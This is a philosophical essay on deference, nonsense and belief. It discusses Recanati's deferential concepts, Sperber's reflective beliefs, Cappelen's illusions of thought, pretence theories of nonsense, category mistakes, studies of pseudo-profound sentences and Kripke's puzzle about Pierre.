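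Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, discusses a variant of Burge's case. A doctor tells a woman who has no idea what arthritis is, "You have arthritis", and she tells her husband, "I have arthritis". The philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has some ailment called "arthritis". Recanati thinks this makes her belief too much about a word. If English speakers called beeches "elms", beeches would be trees called "elms", but they would not be elms. Likewise, having a disease called "arthritis" is not the same as having arthritis, and the woman is worried about the disease itself.

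Recanati's solution depends on a distinction between character and content. The character of a word such as "I" is a constant rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content on a given occasion is the person the rule picks out. The doctor's "you" and the woman's "I" have different characters but the same content, since both refer to her. Recanati proposes that something similar is true of their concepts of arthritis. The doctor has the ordinary concept. The woman has a deferential one, which Recanati writes as

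R<sub>doctor</sub>(arthritis).

In general, R<sub>x</sub>(σ) takes a public word σ and a user of that word, x, who may be a person or a community. Its character is the rule "take whatever content σ has for x". In the woman's case, x is the doctor, for whom the word has the content arthritis, so her concept has that content too. When she thinks "I have arthritis", the content of her thought is that she has arthritis, just as it was for the doctor. Recanati compares the operator R to quotation marks, which affect how she thinks of the disease, as what the doctor calls "arthritis", but not what her thought is about.

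This weakens Sperber's argument from the limited stock of concepts. Sperber himself counts among Lisa's intuitive beliefs the belief that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by "sun". If "whatever the teacher means" works as Recanati's operator does, the content of that belief is already that there are millions of suns. Lisa would then have an intuitive belief with the same content as her teacher's, even though she lacks her teacher's concept. Sperber can still correctly reply that she can't infer much from it, but people who fully share a concept also differ a good deal in how much they can infer with it.

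The operator creates beliefs too easily unless something limits it. If Tom could apply it to the whole German sentence that his friend vouched for, he would believe that there is milk in the fridge, but he does not. The woman understands the rest of her sentence. She knows that arthritis is an ailment, that she has it and that she might ask the doctor for treatment. Deference seems to give a person a belief only if she understands enough of the rest of the sentence to do something with the belief. Watts's ploughman, who understood none of the terms he accepted, is closer to Tom than to the woman.

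Andrew Woodfield objected that Recanati had applied his idea too widely. He agreed that someone who consciously uses a word she does not understand may be thinking of it as if in quotation marks, but he did not think this was true of everyone with an imperfect grasp of a word. Burge's patient, for example, thinks he knows what arthritis is. Recanati's answer is that deference comes in degrees, with many cases between not understanding a word and mastering it. That seems right about children learning words, but it is less convincing for the patient, who does not suspect that he needs help. Burge's argument does not need Recanati's operator, however, because it requires only that the patient's use of the word be judged by the common use.

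Woodfield also pointed out that the person we defer to may be wrong. Thuns discusses a boy called Alf, who learns the word "synecdoche" from a schoolteacher who mistakenly uses it for metonymies in general. (A synecdoche, such as "hands" for workers, is one kind of metonymy.) Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, but gives way when a linguist tells him that it is not. If the operator gave Alf's word his teacher's meaning, Alf would be saying that Cicero's prose is full of metonymies. He and the linguist would not disagree, and he would not have changed his mind. Thuns, following Philippe De Brabanter and colleagues, replies that people can rely on one person for their reasons and on another for the meanings of their words. Alf relies on his teacher's judgement about Cicero, but he means by "synecdoche" what experts in rhetoric mean. Recanati's operator can allow for this if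 x is the community of experts.

### Lacan's followers

A speaker can defer to others about what a word means, and they can defer to others in turn, but Recanati holds that someone in the chain must use the word without deferring. He calls this the Groundedness Thesis. If every English speaker meant by "elm" only what other speakers meant by it, the word would not refer to any particular tree.

Recanati took his example of failure from his own past. In the interview *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira 2014), he recalls being a well-known disciple of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Being a Lacanian, he says, meant trusting Lacan as a "truth-teller", trying without much success to understand him, and engaging in a kind of mimicry. Recanati turned out to be good at it, and he became famous at once when Lacan asked him to speak at his crowded seminar.

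In his 1997 paper, Recanati described Lacan's followers as using his terms to mean whatever he meant by them. But on this account, Lacan meant nothing definite by them either. Cappelen quotes the diagnosis that no user has "the cognitive resources for determining the content of the term", so the sentence expresses no content. The deferential concept still has its character, the rule that leads from the follower to Lacan, but the rule yields no content, much as "that" fails to refer when a speaker points at nothing. So Recanati can treat a schoolchild's sentence and a Lacanian's as working in the same way, although only the child's expresses anything.

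Like the pupil who revered "Blahbedy red", the followers still have meaningful beliefs about the words, such as that Lacan's sentences state something he had discovered. Whether Recanati is right about Lacan is a historical question. As a former disciple, Recanati is a good witness to what the followers did, but his testimony cannot show that Lacan himself had nothing in mind. Cappelen uses the case to illustrate how an illusion of thought might arise, and says that confirming it would take a great deal of historical and textual work.

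Woodfield, and later Thuns, rejected the Groundedness Thesis. Scientists who work together on a disease may all defer to one another on different points, with no final expert, and this does not make the disease's name meaningless. Recanati answers that these scientists defer about the cause of the disease and can already recognise cases of it. Similarly, people could pick out water in lakes and rivers before any chemist knew what it was made of, and they needed experts only to discover its hidden nature. Woodfield also described a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", although not even their guru understands the phrase. They have no agreed cases to examine, so further research would not help them.

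### Witches, cows and rum

Bloch objected that Sperber's account does not match how believers experience their beliefs. He said that for the Zande of central Africa, witches are as obviously part of their surroundings as cows. Sperber replied that an entirely familiar belief can still be reflective, because what makes it reflective is how it depends on reasons. He maintained that the Zande are aware of reasons for their beliefs about witches, such as the authority of diviners, while their beliefs about cows have no such support.

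Bloch next gave the example of compost, which he puts on his garden without a thought. He asked readers to imagine that he also believed in the power of ancestors and always poured a little rum on the ground before drinking. If his cabbages failed or he fell ill, he would start to wonder why these practices should work. A biochemist would explain the compost in terms he could not follow, a wise man would say something obscure about the ancestors, and he would do as each advised. Bloch concluded that people always live in a semi-propositional world and that there is nothing special about beliefs in ancestors.

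Sperber thought that pouring rum for ancestors was better compared with watering plants than with using compost. Gardeners would be puzzled or incredulous to hear of a society with the same climate where nobody waters the plants, and they would expect those plants to do badly. People who pour rum would not be particularly surprised to hear of a society that does nothing similar, and would not automatically expect misfortune there. This test is useful because it is based on what people infer, but it may not measure understanding. Someone could have a clear belief that her own ancestors want rum and other people's do not, in which case her lack of surprise would follow from what she believes.

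Sperber's answer to the claim that everything is semi-propositional is stronger. Philosophers have found cases in which people cannot say whether someone knows a thing or has merely been lucky, such as a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Hardly anyone can define "know" in a way that settles these cases, yet people use the word competently when they decide whom to trust and hold responsible. Their understanding is incomplete by a philosopher's standard but good enough for its purposes, which is all Sperber requires of a propositional belief.

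Ophelia Deroy asked how an observer could tell whether people only half understand a belief or understand it clearly but hold it less firmly. Bloch had questioned his Zafimaniry hosts in Madagascar, who argued happily about whether animals think but left the question unresolved when he asked about the dead. Sperber took this to show that they did not clearly understand the content of some of their beliefs, but weaker conviction would also explain it. Sperber agreed that conversation alone could not settle such questions, and added that people have died for articles of faith that they admitted they could not fully grasp. Their deaths show that people can firmly believe what they do not fully understand, but don't establish whether the Zafimaniry lacked understanding or conviction.

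The psychologist György Gergely joined the debate a few weeks later with *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*. He asked how young children's reflective beliefs could depend on an authority, since young children are notoriously bad at remembering who told them something. He also noted that people often justify an obscure belief by saying that everybody knows it. Sperber answered that a believer need not remember the source, as long as she still believes it was a good one, and that "it is said that" can serve as a validating context. He added that introspection need not reveal whether a belief is intuitive or reflective. This answers Bloch's point about witches and cows. But it is in some tension with Sperber's earlier statement that people hold reflective beliefs while remaining aware of their reasons for them, since we would expect people to notice that awareness.

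Gergely also suspected that there are two kinds of obscurity. A pupil who hears about negative numbers assumes that the idea will eventually make sense and keeps working at it. A believer may treat the Trinity as something she ought not to clear up, because the community shares the mystery and her private solution would set her apart. Sperber doubted that children could tell at the start which obscure statements would later become clear. He thought this helped to explain why religious ideas spread so well. Children accept them as they accept arithmetic they don't yet understand. By adolescence, when the religious ideas turn out to be permanently mysterious, they are already firmly held and have acquired other uses.

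### Bob and the Trinity

In Sperber's view, Bob believes that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, and may believe it as firmly as he believes anything. But he believes it only reflectively, and what he believes is not fully a proposition, because nobody can specify the worlds in which it would be true. Anyone who accepts that belief is a relation to a proposition must say that "Bob believes that the three are one" is at best loosely true. Sperber accepts ordinary standards for such reports, and by those standards Bob counts as believing it.

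If Burge is right, what Bob believes depends on how Christians use the words. Suppose Bob thinks the three are one in the way three slices make one cake. His priest will tell him this is a mistake, and Bob will probably accept the correction, as the patient accepted his doctor's. So Bob can be wrong about the doctrine he believes. But the patient's doctor knew what arthritis was, and Burge's argument cannot give the words a settled meaning if Christians do not use them with one.

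Recanati can count Bob's state as an ordinary belief if somebody understands the doctrine without deferring to anyone else. Bob relies on his teacher, who relies on her priest, who relies on theologians. If the Trinity is beyond all human understanding, this chain cannot end with a human being. A Christian can answer that it ends with God, who revealed the doctrine and understands it, but then whether Bob's belief has the doctrine's content depends on whether such a God exists. Theologians might also give the doctrine some of its content without understanding all of it. They know at least that it rules out three separate gods and the Son's being merely the Father under another name, whereas nobody in Woodfield's sect could say what would count as not being alpha-enlightened.

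## Can someone seem to have a thought and have none?

The members of Woodfield's sect would say that they are thinking something when they repeat that Jesus and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". Rudolf Carnap thought that people who read and write metaphysics are in much the same position. In "The Elimination of Metaphysics through Logical Analysis of Language" (1932), he relied on the verification theory of meaning, on which a sentence asserts only as much as someone could verify. He argued that metaphysicians use "God", "the Infinite" and "the thing in itself" in ways that no observation could bear on, so their sentences assert nothing. He applied the same test to value judgements. On his view, "This act is good" reports an ordinary fact if the speaker gives observable criteria for calling an act good, and otherwise reports nothing.

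Carnap thought metaphysicians were trying to express an attitude to life, which also shows in a person's face or walk. He called them "musicians without musical ability" because they express it badly, in what looks like an argument, while composers express it well without claiming to prove anything. Cappelen notes that it remains unclear why metaphysicians' books have influenced readers so much.

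Carnap assumed that when a sentence has no meaning, the person using it also says nothing and thinks nothing. The stroke patient's case showed that someone can fail to produce a meaningful sentence, and fail to say anything, while still having a thought. A speaker can also say something with a sentence whose meaning is incomplete. Some philosophers hold that the words "Tom is ready" express only part of a proposition, and that the context supplies the rest, such as what he is ready for. Only the failure to have a thought bears directly on belief. Cappelen calls this failure an illusion of thought, a term he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans.

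### Three arguments that it cannot happen

Suppose Martin, Cappelen's stand-in for the philosopher Martin Heidegger, has an illusion of thought while writing down a meaningless sentence. An illusion seems to require a false belief, and the obvious candidate is the belief he would express by saying "I was thinking that p". But Boghossian argues that this report is nonsense if "p" is, so it cannot be false. If so, Martin is not under an illusion.

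Cappelen answers that Martin's mistake can take another form. Martin can attend to the event in his mind and think, "That was a thought." This thought is meaningful whatever the event was, just as "That's a barn" is meaningful when someone says it of a painted film set. If the event had no content, this thought about it is false. Cappelen adds that an illusion may not require a false belief, since a man can have the illusion of a dagger without believing that there is one.

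This defeats the argument, but it does not fully explain the illusion. In *Do Philosophers Talk Nonsense?*, the philosopher Ian Dearden, who doubts that such illusions occur, distinguishes between believing that some words have a meaning and seeming to see the meaning oneself. A traveller who overhears a conversation in Finnish believes it means something, but it does not seem to her that she understands it. It does seem to Martin that he understands his sentence, and "That was a thought" does not explain why.

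Another argument, about reasoning and action, uses Åsa Wikforss's example of Oscar, a man who votes against Bush and goes to rallies. Some theories of content imply that someone like Oscar might have no thought where he seems to have one. Yet from his own point of view he has a thought that he reasons with and acts on, and we would normally use it to explain what he does. Gabriel Segal raised the same objection to denying concepts to people who believe in ghosts.

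Cappelen replies that people are often wrong about what moves them to act, so it is not absurd that someone could also have an illusion of reasoning. He also thinks that other beliefs can explain the person's actions in place of the missing thought, such as Martin's false belief that some event in his mind was a thought worth sharing.

The substitute works well for writing and talking, but less well for a woman who takes the long way home to avoid the ghosts in the churchyard. Believing that some event in her mind was a thought gives her no reason to avoid churchyards in particular. Cappelen could say that she also has an ordinary belief, such as that something in the churchyard will hurt her. But then he has to find a suitable ordinary belief for everything she does about ghosts. He says that his views on both arguments are "by no means settled", and of the two, the argument from action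 needs more work.

His strongest reply is to the remaining argument, that nobody can accuse others of nonsense without the verification theory. Carnap's charge requires only that people can be wrong about whether their words and thoughts have content, and every leading theory of meaning allows this. If words get their meaning from how people use them, a speaker can be wrong about her own habits of use and her community's. If meaning depends on conventions, as David Lewis held, she can be wrong about which conventions exist. If it depends on how someone introduced a word and how others passed it on, she may know nothing about either. This shows that speakers could be producing nonsense without noticing, though it doesn't show that any of them are.

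### Bob, turkeys and intuitions

Cappelen looks for actual cases in the histories of words. He discusses Recanati's Lacanians, who deferred to a man who had no definite meaning in mind, but he thinks words can also fail when there are too many people to defer to. For example, someone might try to use "Bob" for whatever her community calls by that name. Thousands of people, pets and companies are called Bob, and nothing connects her to any one of them in particular. In Cappelen's view, she cannot think that Bob is nice, even though she can say the words "Bob is nice".

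Evans gave the word "turkey" as an example. Europeans first used it for the guinea fowl, which reached them by way of Turkey, and later for the American bird. For a time between these uses, what they thought they knew about turkeys came from both birds, and Evans held that the word then referred to neither.

Cappelen thinks that many philosophers' uses of "intuitive" are in a worse state. He describes a philosopher who does not intend the word's ordinary English meaning, cannot say what she does mean, and defers to the philosophical community. But she unknowingly belongs to several groups that use the word differently, and the supposed experts do not agree on a definition, standard examples or a theoretical role. If she says, "It is intuitive that there are mountains in Switzerland," she expresses nothing, and she only seems to think what she seems to say. She does still think that there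 are mountains in Switzerland, and that her sentence is about Switzerland.

Scott Soames considered what to say if "water" had been introduced defectively. He found it harsh to call the word meaningless, since speakers had used it to convey much information. Cappelen answers that meaningless sentences also convey information, such as that the speaker uttered them and takes them to have a meaning. But a farmer who called out that the turkeys had escaped conveyed more than this, because his family would have known which birds to chase. It seems better to say that his word was indeterminate between two kinds of bird, and that the indeterminacy did not matter on this occasion. Cappelen doubts that indeterminacy is the right description of Evans's case, but he leaves the boundary between indeterminacy and nonsense to later work.

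Cappelen's cases show that someone who talks nonsense need not be careless. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a bullshitter as a person who does not care whether what he says is true. Cappelen's speakers may care a great deal, and may have learned their defective words from teachers they had good reason to trust. Cappelen says his examples are idealised versions of real cases.

### Is all nonsense gibberish?

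Every word in "Goodness is hexagonal" has a dictionary meaning, yet the sentence seems to express nothing. On the austere view of nonsense, which Cora Diamond and A. W. Moore defend, it is no better than gibberish, and Moore compares even the most impressive philosophical nonsense to "Phlump jing ux". They argue that a word's meaning is what it contributes to the meanings of sentences, so the words in a meaningless sentence have nothing to contribute to. "Hexagonal" therefore means no more in "Goodness is hexagonal" than "phlump" does, although it looks and sounds like the word in "The tile is hexagonal". If they are right, a person who accepts such a sentence does not grasp a thought, even partly.

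Oza argues in *Nonsense* that an account of nonsense must explain how people can reason with nonsense and not merely quote it, and that it must not treat nonsense as expressing thoughts.

The austere view does not explain how people reason from nonsense. Someone who takes "Goodness is hexagonal" to make sense will infer that something is hexagonal, and would be mistaken to infer that something is square. If "hexagonal" meant nothing in the premise, neither inference would be better than the other. Similarly, an English speaker learns more from "It is nonsense to say that a picture is a fact" than from "It is nonsense to say that das Bild eine Tatsache ist". Oza argues that, on the austere view, she learns from each only that a string of words has no meaning.

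Oza thinks that Diamond's and Moore's argument depends on an ambiguity in what "a word's meaning" is. Their conclusion would follow if a word's meaning were its contribution to the particular sentence it appears in. But then nobody could understand a new sentence, because what they had learned about its words elsewhere would not apply. If a word's meaning is instead its general contribution to sentences, "hexagonal" can keep its meaning in a meaningless sentence.

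Bogucki's *The Riddle of Understanding Nonsense* (2023) defends Diamond. On his reading, she accepts that language has general rules but treats them as conditional. They specify what "Venus" contributes to a sentence if the sentence makes sense. If it doesn't, we cannot even say whether "Venus" appears in it as a name. This answers the worry about new sentences, but it doesn't explain why one inference from "Goodness is hexagonal" seems better than another. Bogucki himself appeals to pretence to explain that.

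Oza rejects the simpler explanation that "Goodness is hexagonal" expresses a defective thought. If it did, one person could communicate the thought and another could understand it, so calling the sentence nonsense would no longer be much of a criticism. He also doesn't think it helps to say that the thought is neither true nor false. Following Michael Dummett, he holds that the point of an assertion is to rule out possibilities. If someone who said "Goodness is hexagonal" had asserted anything, she would have ruled out every possibility, including the actual one, so her assertion would be false.

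### Pretending that it makes sense

Oza's own solution starts from a children's game in which one child plays a bank robber and some newspapers stand for the cash. When the child runs off with the newspapers, the robber in the game gets away with the cash. The children decide only who the robber is and what counts as cash. The rest of what happens in the game depends on facts about the real child and the real newspapers.

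Oza holds that a person who takes "Goodness is hexagonal" to make sense is in a similar game, with the sentence in place of the newspapers. She arrives at her inference as follows:

1. She takes it that the sentence expresses a thought of the form "a is hexagonal".
2. Any real thought of that form entails that something is hexagonal, and the rules of the game let her bring in real truths unless something in the game conflicts with them.
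3. So within the game, "Goodness is hexagonal" entails that something is hexagonal.

Outside the game, "goodness is hexagonal" entails nothing. Someone who calls it nonsense is like a child who announces, in the middle of a pretend robbery, that the cash is really just newspapers.

An obvious objection is that sincere believers are not pretending. Oza replies that, in his sense, people pretend if they proceed on the supposition that the sentence makes sense, even if they don't intend to pretend. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "pretence", but the explanation depends on the supposition, not on what we call it.

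Jody Azzouni has objected to pretence theories that people also reason from pretended claims to real ones. Someone might argue that a picture is a fact, that if a picture is a fact then some facts are hard to understand, and therefore that some facts are hard to understand. Oza accepts that this argument is valid only within the game and gives no reason to believe its conclusion outside it. The same would apply to a meaningless creed. A believer might reason from the creed to the meaningful belief that she should visit prisoners. She would really hold this belief, but her argument would not support it.

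In a footnote, Oza suggests how a belief report could be true even though it contains nonsense. "Wittgenstein believes that a picture is a fact" would be true, roughly, if Wittgenstein took part in a pretence in which "A picture is a fact" is true. Oza does not develop the suggestion, but if he is right, such reports can be true even when there is no proposition for the person to believe. However, this report would then describe how Wittgenstein treats a sentence. In that respect he would be like the pupil who revered "Blahbedy red", except that he can also draw apparent consequences from his sentence.

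L. J. Keller and J. A. Keller defend the existence of illusions of thought in *Saying Nothing and Thinking Nothing* and offer a different explanation. According to Bogucki, they rely on the language of thought hypothesis and distinguish a state of believing from its content. A person who accepts a meaningless sentence has a counterpart of it in her mental language, stored with her other beliefs. So she is in a real state of believing, but that state has no content. The Kellers also argue that she usually has good reason to think her sentence has content.

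Bogucki objects that an empty mental sentence is no easier to understand than an empty English one, and he doubts that it could explain reasoning. People who think that witches cast spells (another defective sentence, according to the Kellers) conclude that witches are dangerous and should be avoided, and he does not see how states without content could be connected in this way. But defenders of a language of thought usually hold that the mind gets from one mental sentence to another by responding to their form, as a calculator does with numerals, and two empty sentences can still have related forms. The Kellers can therefore explain the reasoning fairly well. It is less clear that the states they describe are beliefs, since representationalists normally require a belief to have content as well as the right role.

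### How could anyone tell?

Dearden asks how one person could establish that another means nothing by what she sincerely says. His main example is the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who claimed that it is nonsense to say that people have experiences while asleep, because nobody could verify it. But Malcolm had to understand that statement to work out whether any evidence would bear on it. He also could not refute it in the usual way, by deriving something absurd from it, because nonsense has no consequences. Oza can reply that a critic may pretend the statement makes sense and reason from it until the pretence breaks down. This does not help with Malcolm's argument, which did not depend on finding a breakdown.

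Dearden also notes that there are no uncontroversial examples of philosophical nonsense. Everyone agrees that people make mistakes in arithmetic, and anyone can give an example. But when a philosopher calls a sentence nonsense, it still seems meaningful to others, and often even to that philosopher.

Dearden looks outside philosophy for better evidence that someone can seem to have a thought and have none. People on drugs sometimes write down what strikes them as a profound insight and later find that they wrote gibberish. He considers this perhaps the nearest thing to empirical evidence, but they may have meant something at the time and forgotten what it was. He is more cautious about the jumbled speech of some people with schizophrenia, because psychiatrists such as R. D. Laing have thought that a patient listener could understand it. He does not claim to have shown that illusions of having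 a thought are impossible, but he suspects that philosophers who accuse others of nonsense are using a narrower notion of meaning than the ordinary one.

Cappelen's method avoids part of the difficulty, because an investigator can trace how people introduced a word and passed it on without having to understand the sentences they used it in. But Dearden insists that a speaker may mean something by words that have no accepted meaning. Cappelen can conclude that such a speaker thinks nothing only if he assumes, as Burge does, that what a person thinks can depend on how others use her words. Someone who rejects this assumption will say that each philosopher who uses "intuitive" means something of her own by it, however vague.

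### Can Jane believe that the number two is green?

"Goodness is hexagonal" is a category mistake, a grammatical sentence whose words all have meanings but which applies a description to the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives another example, "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast", and notes that such sentences are odd in a different way from a plain falsehood like "2 + 2 = 5" and from an ungrammatical string like "The ran this". Michel, in *Can We Think Nonsense?*, asks whether category mistakes express anything a person could think or are just nonsense, as Carnap held.

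Ofra Magidor argues that category mistakes are meaningful, partly from reports of people's attitudes. "Jane believes that the number two is green" could apparently be true. If it is true, it is meaningful, and a meaningful sentence cannot contain a meaningless clause, so "The number two is green" is also meaningful. A review of her book *Category Mistakes* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example "Liza dreamt that John was pregnant" and adds that category mistakes have adequate translations. Magidor explains their oddness by presupposition. "The number two is green" might presuppose, for example, that the number two is the kind of thing that has a colour. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* also lists Nicholas Asher as a defender of this approach.

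On this view, Jane has an ordinary belief with a very strange content. According to Bogucki, the view holds that such contents are false in every possible world. As with contradictions, this gives its supporters a reason to treat propositions as having parts rather than as sets of possible worlds.

Those who think that category mistakes are nonsense can deny that the report about Jane is true. The four-step argument supports this denial only if they have already shown that the clause is nonsense. A better reply is that Magidor's test may count meaningless sentences as meaningful. Bogucki suggests that people can also say "David believes that the cat on the mat is phlump", and nobody wants to conclude that "phlump" has a meaning. Magidor's supporters can answer that this report is true only if it is about David's attitude to a word. Translation supports their answer, because "The number two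 is green" is easy to translate into German, whereas a translator could only copy out "phlump".

One could also accept that the sentence has a meaning, built up from its words and grammar, but deny that it has a content anyone could believe. This accounts for the translations. But the report seems to give the content of Jane's belief, so anyone who gives this reply must still explain how the report could be true. Oza would say it is true because Jane takes part in a pretence.

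Jane's reasoning does not show whether she believes that two is green. She might have seen the numeral 2 printed in green, in which case she may only have an ordinary belief about the numeral. But she might instead insist that the number itself is green, and infer that some number is green and that two is not red. Magidor would expect this of someone with a false belief, and Oza would expect it of someone who supposes that a meaningless sentence makes sense. Magidor's explanation is simpler, because it treats Jane like any other person who is wrong about something. But, as Dearden objects to those who call such sentences false, "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" would then have a truth value too.

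### Random sentences that sound profound

Psychologists have tested whether people find meaning in sentences that nobody meant. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) used two websites that arrange randomly chosen buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 280 Canadian undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". About 27 per cent of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more, and about 18 per cent averaged below 2.

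Across four studies, people who rated these sentences higher tended to do worse on tests of reflective thinking and to believe more in the paranormal. The researchers found weaker links for ratings of conventional wise sayings and of mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues (2019) later used the same type of sentence in Slovakia and Romania, and again found that people who rated them as profound were more inclined to accept other ill-founded claims.

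A student could rate a sentence as profound without believing it. The instructions asked the students to think about what each sentence might mean, and defined "profound" as having deep meaning. The scale let them rate a sentence as not at all profound, but gave them no way to say that it meant nothing. A student could give a 3 because she suspected that the sentence had a deep meaning she had not found. She would then have a belief about the sentence, as Watts's ploughman did. The ratings also do not show whether she would draw any conclusions from the sentence, act on it or notice if someone contradicted it.

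Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that readers may find real meaning in a sentence even when nobody intended any, as people do with Zen riddles. Pennycook and colleagues replied that the sentences are bullshit anyway because of how the websites produce them. They may be right, but Dalton's point still matters for what the students thought. A student who read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as saying that contented people worry less had an ordinary thought, whether or not the sentence expresses it. To find an illusion of thought, an experimenter would have to ask the students to put each sentence in their own words and say what would make it false, then look for those who felt sure they understood it but could do neither. Even they might have had a thought they couldn't put into words.

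## How does coherence within a mind differ from coherence judged from outside?

A student might find that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" fits everything else she thinks about life, while a critic complains that it makes no sense. They need not be disagreeing, because "coherent" has two senses, for which philosophers have no settled names. Here, internal coherence means how well one mind's states fit together, as that mind grasps them. It includes whether a person's beliefs are consistent, whether she can draw conclusions from them and whether they guide her actions. External coherence means whether what she says or believes makes sense by standards outside her mind, such as public meaning, logic and links to the world.

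A person can have either without the other.

| | Makes sense by outside standards | Does not make sense by outside standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits her other states** | Sydney wants a beer, thinks there is one in the fridge and walks over to get it. | Burge's patient worries about the "arthritis" in his thigh and asks his doctor to treat it. |
| **Does not fit her other states** | A student recites "Force equals mass times acceleration" but can only guess which of two trolleys will speed up more under the same push. | The pupil who reveres the words "Blahbedy red" can do nothing with them except repeat them. |

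The student's formula is correct and would sound right to a physicist, but it is hardly connected to the rest of what she thinks. In a conflict, by contrast, two of a person's states are connected well enough to clash.

### When attitudes clash

A person can be incoherent because what she believes is contradictory, or because her attitudes clash even though what she believes is consistent. "The door is locked and the door is not locked" is a contradiction no matter who believes it. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* gives an example of the second kind. Fabian believes that most women find him extremely attractive, but when he reflects on it, he also believes that his evidence for this is poor. He knows that men like him tend to overestimate their attractiveness, and that the women he approaches often ask him to leave them alone. Both beliefs could be true, since a man can be attractive and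 have little evidence of it, but it is hard to see how Fabian could keep both firmly in mind. He holds on to them by distracting himself with his sports car and its stereo whenever he starts to think about the matter.

Worsnip uses cases like this to define incoherence. A set of attitudes is incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one under "full transparency". This means that she knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or mentally separating them. She need not realise that they break any rule. If Fabian announced that he was attractive even though all his evidence was against it, we would take it as a joke, or suspect that one of his "beliefs" was really a hope or a fantasy.

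Worsnip allows that a set of attitudes may have only one member, so a single belief that the door is both locked and not locked is also incoherent. But many beliefs with impossible contents are not incoherent. Someone who thinks that 9139 is a prime number believes something that could not be true, yet she can be fully aware of her belief without feeling any pressure to give it up. Incoherence also comes in degrees. A woman may clearly see that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and still not intend to. Worsnip counts this as mildly incoherent because she is disposed to bring her belief and her intentions into line, but the disposition is weak enough for something to block it.

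A philosopher who argues that some contradictions are true might say, with a clear head, that she believes one. Worsnip replies that any theory of belief implies that some people misreport their own beliefs, and she may be one of them. He also says that anyone who can make sense of her believing both sides should conclude that she isn't incoherent. These replies protect the definition, but we can't use it to decide whether she is misreporting her beliefs or is coherent after all.

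### Pierre, Londres and London

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, the philosopher Saul Kripke (1979) described a man whose beliefs seem to contradict each other although he has reasoned perfectly well. The case relies on two principles that people routinely use to report what others think. The principle of disquotation is that a normal speaker of a language who sincerely assents to "p" after reflection believes that p. The principle of translation is that if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is also true.

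1. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. From what he has heard of London he thinks it is pretty, and he says, "Londres est jolie."
2. By disquotation in French, Pierre croit que Londres est jolie.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, none of whom knows French. He comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He still assents to "Londres est jolie", because he takes it for granted that Londres is some other city.
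5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Steps 3 and 5 attribute contradictory beliefs to Pierre. Yet he could be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. In Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen", and he could not work out by reasoning alone that the two names refer to the same city. Kripke stipulated that both reports are de dicto, so he did not mean Pierre to be a case like Quine's Ralph.

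A stronger form of disquotation makes things worse, because it leaves the observer, rather than Pierre, holding a contradiction. Under this form, a speaker who is not reticent believes that p if and only if she is disposed to assent to "p" on reflection. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so the observer must conclude that he does not believe that London is pretty, although by step 3 he does.

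Kripke used Pierre's case to answer an objection to the view that a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the person or thing it stands for. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman may assent to "Cicero was bald" but not to "Tully was bald". Philosophers had used such cases against the view, since it implies that the two sentences express the same proposition. The same trouble arises in Pierre's case without anyone swapping one English name for another, so Kripke thought it unfair to blame the view.

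### What does Pierre believe?

*Some Lessons from Kripke's 'A Puzzle About Belief'* recounts that Kripke considered denying Pierre one of the two beliefs and rejected the idea. Pierre believed that London was pretty before he left France, and he has never changed his mind. In English he uses "London" just as his neighbours do, and his French childhood is no reason to deny him a belief that we would readily credit to them. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to him. That is hard to accept, because nobody would have hesitated to ascribe the first belief to him if he had stayed in France.

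Others accept that Pierre has both beliefs, since people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* describes this response as popular. It is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Pierre, unlike most people who contradict themselves, has nothing to correct in his reasoning.

Another suggestion is that Pierre's words express his belief only roughly. According to *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs*, we may translate his French sentence as "London is pretty" and still report only that he thinks the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty. This works for prettiness, which can vary from street to street, but not for another of Kripke's examples. Ignacy Paderewski was both a famous pianist and a politician. A man who thinks these were two people with the same name may assent to "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the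 pianist and deny it when thinking of the politician. This case involves a single language, so translation cannot explain the conflict either.

Laurier argues that Kripke's examples are only variants of older problems, including Quine's. If so, the reports specify which city Pierre's beliefs are about but not how he thinks of it, and he is no more inconsistent than Ralph. However, Seymour (1988) points out in *Les énoncés de croyance et l'énigme de Kripke* that, on this reading, the stronger form of disquotation still requires the observer to say of London both that Pierre believes it to be pretty and that he does not believe it to be pretty.

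Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, blames the puzzle on the assumption that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" relates Pierre to the very proposition that "London is pretty" expresses. He imagines a world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so that the French called it "Londres" and praised it to Pierre. London decayed into a slum, where Pierre ended up. For Pierre, everything would have been just as it actually was. If someone told him that this was the real world, nothing would surprise him, except perhaps that all his beliefs were right. So this world fits everything he believes, although London is not pretty in it. Lewis concludes that Pierre's belief is about whatever city plays a certain role for him, and that this city might not have been London.

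If Lewis is right, the first premise of the four-step argument against believing nonsense is false even for an ordinary sentence about London. Pierre's belief still has content, but the reporter's words do not express it exactly.

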